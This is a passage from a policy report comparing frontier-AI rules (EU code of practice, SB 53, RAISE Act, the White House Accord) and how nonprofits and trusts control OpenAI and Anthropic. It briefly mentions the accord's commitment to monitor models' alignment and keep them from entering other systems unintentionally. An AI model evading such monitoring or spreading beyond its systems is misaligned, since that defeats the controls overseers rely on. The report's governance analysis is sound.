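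The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator. It must show the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and record each failure and the reason for it. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. This forecast could give a regulator time to prepare, and the American laws have no equivalent requirement.

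The code covers physical security and insider threats as well as hacking, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. METR's template includes encrypting model weights and limiting unmonitored access to them. The template exempts models weaker than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this rule to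 the EU's rules on data breaches, but doubts whether it will hold in practice. If it does, it should weaken lawyers' incentive, noted earlier, to hide an investigation's findings.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10bn, the maximum is $300m, which equals the cost of the most expensive programme in the worked example. Of these penalties, only the EU's are large enough to change such a host's decision.

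### Federal law and the White House Accord

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but Congress has not overridden either state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Neither state requires audits. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

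The dispute was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports on EPIC, which has fought every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to remain after the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard could follow. A host should therefore prepare for both state laws. Both let officials accept an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, so Congress could spare companies duplicate reports without overriding the states.

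The Trump administration has so far preferred a pledge. On 29 September 2026 the president and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The two-page text has four commitments:

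- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and hears from both sets of auditors.

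None of the four specifically addresses the theft of weights. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that day, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

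Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and until then they will have no agreed measure to apply. A host could meet every December deadline by signing a contract, naming a team and publishing a plan.

### The instruments side by side

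| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of systemic-risk models on the EU market | Six signatories |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 for new models | Signed September 2026 |
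| Board oversight | Directors see staff warnings quarterly | No specific duty | Company must assign responsibility for oversight of risk | Independent board committee |
| Internal controls | Publish and follow own framework | Publish and follow own framework, with more detail | State-of-the-art framework; repeat assessment until risk is acceptable | Monitoring of models, checked by an internal team |
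| Weight security | Describe protection of unreleased weights | Describe protection of unreleased weights | Adequate protection against hackers, intruders and insiders | No specific commitment |
| Outside audit | Describe use of third parties; no compulsory audit | Describe use of third parties; no compulsory audit | External evaluation of models, with exceptions | External auditor or evaluator |
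| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | None |
| Staff protection | Ban on retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the final Act | EU whistleblower law; code promotes a healthy risk culture | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation | 3% of turnover or €15m | None |

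### Three hosts

From January 2027, all three sets of legal duties apply, for example, to a Californian company that has $2bn in annual sales, trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and offers it in New York and Europe. The accord applies only if the company signs it. The company may also have obligations specific to it, as OpenAI does under conditions that two state attorneys general attached to its restructuring.

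Suppose this company finds that a thief has copied its weights, and nobody has yet been hurt. If it follows the EU code, it has five days to tell the AI Office. It does not have to send an incident report to California or New York. If the theft later leads to an injury, it would have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. One incident team could meet all three deadlines by working to the shortest, and a sensible host would warn the American authorities at the start anyway.

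A nonprofit laboratory with a $40m budget would probably train nothing above 10²⁶ operations, in which case neither state law would apply. If it did exceed that threshold, it would have to publish basic facts about each model it released, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It would not need a framework or have to summarise the risks of internal use. The penalty clauses in both laws cover only large developers, so the laboratory could not be fined under them for failing to report an incident. A laboratory above the threshold would count as a large developer if a company with large revenues controlled it, because the revenue test includes affiliates. In Europe the lower threshold could apply to it sooner, though the code allows simpler compliance for small organisations.

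Both state laws also count only the computing power that a developer itself uses. A laboratory that obtained another company's frontier weights and fine-tuned them using little computing power would therefore not be a frontier developer. Neither law would require it to describe how it guards the weights, even if they were not public and the laboratory was therefore an attractive target for thieves.

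Whether these laws cover a university depends on the jurisdiction and on what the university does with its model. New York's exemption for academic research would not cover a spin-off company that sells the model. California's SB 53 applies to any "person" but does not define the word, so it is unclear whether it covers a public university. That could matter soon, because the law also calls for the state's planned public computing cluster to sit within the University of California if possible. In the EU, a university that only studied its model could probably rely on the research exemption, but one that released it might not. A university host therefore needs to adopt its own rules, or its funders or computing providers need to impose them.

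### Pledges or binding rules

President Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the signatories would be "policing each other". He reasoned that their companies are at stake if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

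A company's own stake does little to protect outsiders, as the worked example showed. Mutual policing is more promising, because one host's choices depend on another's. But as with the airlines, companies will keep a promise only while they lose little by doing so. The accord will therefore probably work for measures such as hiring an auditor, but not for those that delay a profitable release. The companies have agreed to meet regularly, which may help, since a company that expects to deal with the others again has more reason to keep its word.

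Defenders of voluntary rules can also argue that such rules take effect sooner and can require more than laws do. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect nineteen months later with a tenth of the original penalties. The accord had deadlines within ten weeks of its signing, and it includes a board committee and an external auditor, which neither New York nor California requires. Companies also know more than regulators about how to secure their models. But the accord applies only to those who signed it, and a company under financial pressure can drop out when its promises become expensive. California's legislature justified compulsory reporting partly on the ground that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent.

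*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, looks for lessons in seven security regimes from American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The report found that such regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement, and that security suffers when any of these is weak. SB 53 has a means of enforcement but sets no security standard, and the accord provides for checks but not enforcement.

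They set out four models for AI. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| Model | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards compulsory for high-risk developers; a regulator inspects, fines and can suspend operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business must meet standards for it | Medium | Medium | Medium |
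| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, requires outside audits and can withdraw certificates | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their practices; government shares intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Light |

The accord is closest to self-regulation. Like industry certification, it includes an outside audit, but nobody can issue or revoke a certificate. The EU's system is closest to government-enforced standards, although the company chooses most of its own security measures. No American rule yet matches the government-enforced model, in which government testers would try to break into a host's systems.

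Mitch and colleagues think that government-led regimes and strict standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the risk is smaller. They see government-enforced standards as the best hope of stopping thieves who work for a foreign state. Heavy requirements could shut out small laboratories. That is a good reason to scale the duties to the danger of the model, but not to exempt a small host with dangerous weights, since a thief will choose the easiest target.

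The accord's signatories could give their pledges some legal force without a new law. A company that wrote the board committee, the external auditor and the January standards into its SB 53 framework would be liable for up to $1m each time it failed to follow them. It could still remove a promise later, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Frameworks are public, so anyone can check which signatories have done this.

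## How nonprofits and trusts are given control of a host

American law leaves most decisions about risk to a host's own directors, so it matters a great deal who chooses them and whose interests they must serve. OpenAI and Anthropic each let a separate body, rather than shareholders, choose most or all of their directors. Each body's job is to protect people outside the company. The two bodies are the OpenAI Foundation, which is a charity, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no part of the company.

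### Who pays for precautions

In the earlier worked example, a controller that bore the full cost of precautions would choose the $300m programme only if it valued an outsider's dollar at about 29 cents or more. A controller that owns only part of the host bears only part of that cost. With 26% of the invented host, the share of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation held in October 2025, it would bear $65m of the extra $250m a year needed to move from the $50m programme to the $300m one. It would make that move if it valued an outsider's dollar at 8 cents.

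Owning a stake does not supply those 8 cents. The 26% owner pays 26% of the cost of precautions and suffers 26% of the host's own loss in a disaster. If it cares only about money, its best choice, like any other shareholder's, is to do nothing.

A trustee with no stake pays nothing for precautions, so even one who cares very little about outsiders will prefer the $300m programme. But the trustee may also choose precautions that cost more than they save. Suppose a further programme costs $2bn a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. It costs $1.7bn more than the $300m programme and saves society $52m in expected losses. A trustee who looked only at the risk to outsiders would still choose it, and the host might go bankrupt or lose its place to a less careful rival. Somebody in the structure therefore has to care about costs too, usually the directors whom the trustee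 appoints.

These sums assume that the controller knows what the host is doing and can change it. Whether it can depends on its legal powers.

### Limits on profit

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. The nonprofit can still pay salaries, sell services and own shares in companies. The rule prevents the people in charge from keeping for themselves what the organisation saves by skimping on precautions. They may still skimp on precautions for prestige, for a bigger budget or to be first with a discovery.

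The rule also prevents a nonprofit from selling shares in itself, which limits how it can pay for expensive research. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to finance its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee. The ban on distributing profit does not apply to such a subsidiary, so its other shareholders can keep their part of the gains.

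A cap on investors' returns is a milder limit, and OpenAI's subsidiary had one until October 2025. Any profit above 100 times an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so an investor with $10m in the company could have made up to $1bn.

A cap on investors' returns makes some gambles less attractive. An investor might have to choose between a certain return of 50 times the investment and a one-in-five chance of 400 times, with nothing otherwise. Without a cap, the gamble looks better because it returns 80 times the investment on average. A cap of 100 times reduces that average to 20 times, so the certain return looks better. But the same cap changes nothing if the choice is between a certain 5 times and a one-in-five chance of 40 times, because neither return reaches it. A cap does not make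 investors account for what outsiders could lose, however low it is set. OpenAI removed its cap when it restructured, which it argued was necessary to raise enough capital.

### Choosing the directors

A controller that can appoint and remove directors can replace a board that ignores danger. Directors who know this may change their decisions before they are replaced. This gives the controller influence over everything the board decides, including budgets, the choice of chief executive and whether to start a training run.

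The power to appoint and remove directors works slowly, however. No controller could have found and appointed new directors during Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. A controller also cannot simply tell directors how to vote, because once in office they owe their duties to the company. It will remove a director only if it learns that something is wrong.

Special voting shares let a nonprofit or trust keep the power to choose directors while the company raises money. A charity that holds 60% of the votes will lose its majority if the company sells enough new shares. A special share can carry a fixed right, such as electing four of the seven directors, however many other shares exist.

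Founders often use such shares to keep control, and investors have grown used to them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The special shares probably did not cause the difference, since the most sought-after companies can most easily impose such terms. But the figures suggest that a host can deny investors control and still attract their money.

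A special share protects a controller's position whether the controller governs well or badly. It does not determine how the holder votes, and the holder may be able to give the share up unless another rule prevents it.

### Vetoes and duties

A controller with a veto over releases can use it at once, without needing a majority on the company's board or new directors. But the controller can only use it to stop things, not to make a host spend money on security or pass on a worrying test result. A veto limited to releases can also come late. It would not have covered the weeks of internal use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

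OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, explains that directors of a PBC have a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit stated in the company's certificate of incorporation.

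This duty allows directors to be cautious but rarely requires it. Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy it by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The board of the invented host could discuss the three programmes, choose any of them and probably defend its choice in court. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and most of them gain from higher profits. To sue, they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2m if that is less.

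A stricter version requires directors to consider only the mission, at least on some subjects. Directors then do not need a commercial reason to delay a release and cannot use one to justify hurrying it. The weak point is the wording of the mission. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves that aim.

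### Enforcement by an attorney general

The people a charity serves are often too numerous or scattered to sue it, so a state attorney general acts for them. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court for neglecting their duties without waiting for a disaster or finding an injured victim, which avoids two of the main weaknesses of liability.

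Attorneys general supervise charities but have no comparable role over PBCs. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general of the two states can influence OpenAI's commercial arm mainly by holding the nonprofit's directors to account, for example if they fail to remove a company director who undermines the mission. Attorneys general also have many other charities to watch and little expertise in AI. They can easily show that a required meeting never took place, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that directors who met and studied the evidence accepted too much risk.

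### OpenAI's terms of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and have the nonprofit fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, negotiated an outcome in which the nonprofit kept control. On 28 October 2025 the commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

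Taylor (2025), who chairs the Foundation's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation received shares worth about $130bn. Its stake was 26% of the company. Microsoft had 27%, and employees and other investors had about 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

That target requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed when the public might need caution, and could bias decisions on releases. The warrant makes the Foundation less like a controller with no interest in profit. The Foundation must spend its gains on charity, but a director may easily believe that another hundred billion dollars for medical research justifies a little more risk.

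**Control of the board.** Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum describes only its power to appoint them as "sole". Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC's certificate of incorporation also allows shareholders to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

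If votes follow the stakes above, shareholders other than the Foundation hold 74% of the votes and would need about 90% of those to reach two-thirds of the total. Microsoft could prevent that by siding with the Foundation. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, less than 80% of the others' votes would be enough. Investors could remove a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

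The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can elect directors. These approvals stop the company from diluting the Foundation's power, but the memorandum still lets the Foundation's board decide to surrender that power by giving up its Class N stock.

**Overlapping boards.** When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The California memorandum required at least one more to leave the PBC's board within a year, so as few as two Foundation directors must be off that board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each organisation, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

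Most of the PBC's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the PBC's board decides who meets that test. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors of both bodies are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them becomes meaningless. This seems the most serious flaw in the design, because most of the Foundation's other powers also depend on its directors' willingness to use them.

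On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The memorandum cites the section of Delaware law that lets a certificate of incorporation change how a board runs a company. The mission-only rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, and the PBC board's own decisions on the same matters. Other decisions fall under the ordinary balancing duty. Not For Private Gain criticises the inclusion of lobbying among them, because it lets the company weigh profit when lobbying on the laws that govern releases, even though it may not do so when deciding on a release.

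The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the company cannot abolish it. It oversees safety and security in model development and deployment, and a contract gives it approval rights over the PBC's actions in these areas. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The memorandum named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair and gave the chair the right to attend all PBC board and committee meetings and see whatever the PBC's directors see.

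The exact scope of the committee's authority depends on a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published, and on "current practice" before the restructuring. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases. It is less clear whether the SSC could also halt a training run or internal use, though it could argue so from its oversight of development and its right to require safeguards. Part-time directors would need staff and outside experts to use such powers over a company with thousands of employees, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to provide the committee with either. The closest provision is a general right for the Foundation to use the PBC's research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

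The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

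The memorandum gives California no right to refuse a change, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court in San Francisco that OpenAI had broken the agreement or that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. Both states have reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a more accommodating attorney general could agree to end it. One commentator told Fortune (2026) they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to relax their terms because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

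OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the new terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any with human-level intelligence. The company still follows a charter that promises to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. This promise would directly address the racing problem, but it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain concludes that it does not legally bind the company.

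### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which was never a charity, designed its trust voluntarily. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit corporation law allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public, a gap the trust is meant to fill. Most trusts are managed for beneficiaries, such as the founder's children, but this one is a "purpose trust", which is managed for an aim. It has five trustee seats, each with a one-year term.

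Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company cannot appoint them by itself, but it could influence the choice through consultation, and no one outside the trust and the company has a say. By late October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good body for general governance but not an AI safety body.

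Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, that elects and removes directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four of them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's reading of the certificate of incorporation, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust is slow to fill one of its four seats, its directors lose their majority, and the chief executive can then decide a three-to-three split.

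Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trust has no veto, so it can object only through the directors it has chosen, who must still balance safety against stockholders' financial interests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the S-1 that the trust also has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

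**The founders' share.** The S-1 sets out five classes of stock for Anthropic as a listed company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors whom the trust does not elect | No |
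| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Class N therefore means opposite things at the two companies. It carries the nonprofit's control at OpenAI and almost no votes at Anthropic.

Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven founders together own about a tenth of it. They have pledged to give most of that away, but would still keep their 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders. It lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board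 would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses the exemption to let Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, sit on that committee.

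**How shareholders can override the trust.** A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows as the trust gains power. The argument for this is that trustees who choose their own successors might behave badly, and somebody must be able to remove them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that a trust may have little power over stockholders who can rewrite or abolish it. A paper that Fortune reported on in June 2026 rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, and says the key difference is that a supermajority of investors can terminate Anthropic's trust.

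The trust's protection depends on the size of that majority. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a partly automated reference page, one of two routes to an amendment before November 2025 required 75% of the relevant votes. Anyone with more than 25% could have blocked that route. Some reports put the later threshold at 85%. If they are right, anyone with more than 15% can block removal, so a few loyal holders could preserve the trust even if all the other investors opposed it.

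The founders' new share carries 50.1% of the votes. If those votes counted towards an 85% threshold for removing the trust, no one could remove it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes to remove it themselves. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors, but it can restrain Anthropic's founders and employees only while enough of them accept it.

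It is also unclear who would defend the trust's purpose in court. Those who can enforce the trust agreement include the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Neither would obviously defend outsiders' interests in a dispute over profit. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California has with OpenAI.

OpenAI's written terms therefore give its controller more legal force. The SSC can halt a release, directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety, and state officials can sue. Anthropic's trustees have fewer powers but are more independent of the business, since they have no stake in it and do not sit on its board. A new host would do best to give its controllers the powers that OpenAI's terms grant, choose people as independent as Anthropic's trustees, and publish the full terms.

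### Hosts that are nonprofit throughout

A laboratory can also avoid having a commercial arm. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, are both nonprofits with no shareholders. Neither therefore needs a trust or a special share to limit investors' control.

The difficulty for a nonprofit laboratory is raising enough money. Anthropic has raised $141bn, according to Mowshowitz. That is more than the OpenAI Foundation's whole stake was worth in October 2025, when Taylor called the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. A nonprofit laboratory will probably have to work on smaller models, study models that others build or rely on a shared cluster. It can still reduce risk by inventing safety methods that companies adopt, but it cannot control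 whether they adopt them.

A nonprofit has no impatient investors, so it can abandon a dangerous line of research more easily than a company that has promised customers a product. It may move slowly in other ways, because donors and grant-makers pay for particular projects and it cannot raise money for computers by selling shares.

Nonprofits are less accountable than people might expect. The directors of many nonprofits choose their own successors. Donors can stop giving, and officials can act if directors misuse charitable assets, but a host does not need approval from either to run an experiment. Nonprofit status also does not determine how cautious a host will be with its models. Ai2, for example, lets anyone download the weights of its models, so it does not need to protect them from theft, but it cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Publishing weights helps outside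 researchers and does little harm as long as the models are well behind the frontier. A laboratory that reached the frontier would have to reconsider the practice, and its board would decide what its mission required without answering to a higher authority.

### Hosts inside ordinary companies

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta runs its AI research in-house. No charity or trust elects the directors of Alphabet or Meta. Both companies can pay for research from advertising revenue, so they depend less on outside investors than a start-up does. A single chain of command also lets each company start or stop a project quickly.

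The founders of Meta and Alphabet also hold special voting shares, which give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet. Ordinary investors therefore cannot force these companies to hurry, and outsiders can force them to slow down only through the law. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the founders also own large stakes, and the directors have no mission-only duty to disregard those stakes when safety is at issue. An ordinary company's board can usually abolish an internal safety committee it has created, even one with impressive powers. OpenAI's board cannot abolish the SSC, because it belongs to the Foundation.

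A rich parent is better for outsiders in one respect, because it can pay for more of the damage it causes. By Trout's figures, Alphabet and Meta each have enough to lose that strict liability would lead them to choose the $300m programme in the worked example out of self-interest, if victims could win in court. A small nonprofit laboratory might have no money to compensate anyone, even with the best intentions.

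## What nonprofit and trust control has done in practice

Legal control gives people little power when they depend on someone else for money, computers or staff. Two episodes showed this before the current structures at OpenAI and Anthropic had been seriously tested. DeepMind asked its owner for independence and did not get it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but had to take him back within days.

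### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Its founders thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. They negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, and one proposal was to use the same structure as nonprofits. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477m in 2019, the same year its parent wrote off about £1.1bn of the laboratory's debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of funding and computing power. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the research and probably most of the researchers. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, which tied it more closely to the parent.

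Nobody can tell whether an independent DeepMind would have been more careful, since it might have had to raise money from less patient investors. But the case shows that founders who want an outside body to control a host should arrange it before they sell, because afterwards the buyer has no reason to agree.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial subsidiary, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and pressure from investors.

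More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computers and held a licence to its technology. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people continued their research at Microsoft, outside any nonprofit's control. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn.

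This is weaker evidence against nonprofit control than it first appears. An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The directors also explained very little, so employees had no obvious reason to side with them. Staff might well accept the delay of one release over a stated danger, since this would threaten far fewer livelihoods than removing a popular chief executive. Altman's win was also incomplete at first, because he returned without his board seat and did not regain it until March 2024.

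The directors also seem to have known less about the company than one would expect given their powers. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

### The safety committee's record

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release without removing anyone, which is a narrower power than the one the board used in 2023. Outsiders know about the committee's record mostly from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, filed it in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

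By September, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring terms, the case had not changed who controls the company. The OpenAI Foundation still held the special stock that lets it choose directors, and the PBC had not amended its certificate of incorporation. The trial's main contribution was sworn testimony from OpenAI's directors.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay. He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times, and he reported no pushback. His testimony is the best available evidence that the nonprofit can slow the company down, and the delays happened without a public crisis or revolt.

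It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence. Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee used its power. The SSC is older than the restructuring, so one or both requests may predate the current terms. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has made only minor requests. A week's wait for a test to finish would be much weaker evidence of its power than a three-month block on a profitable product.

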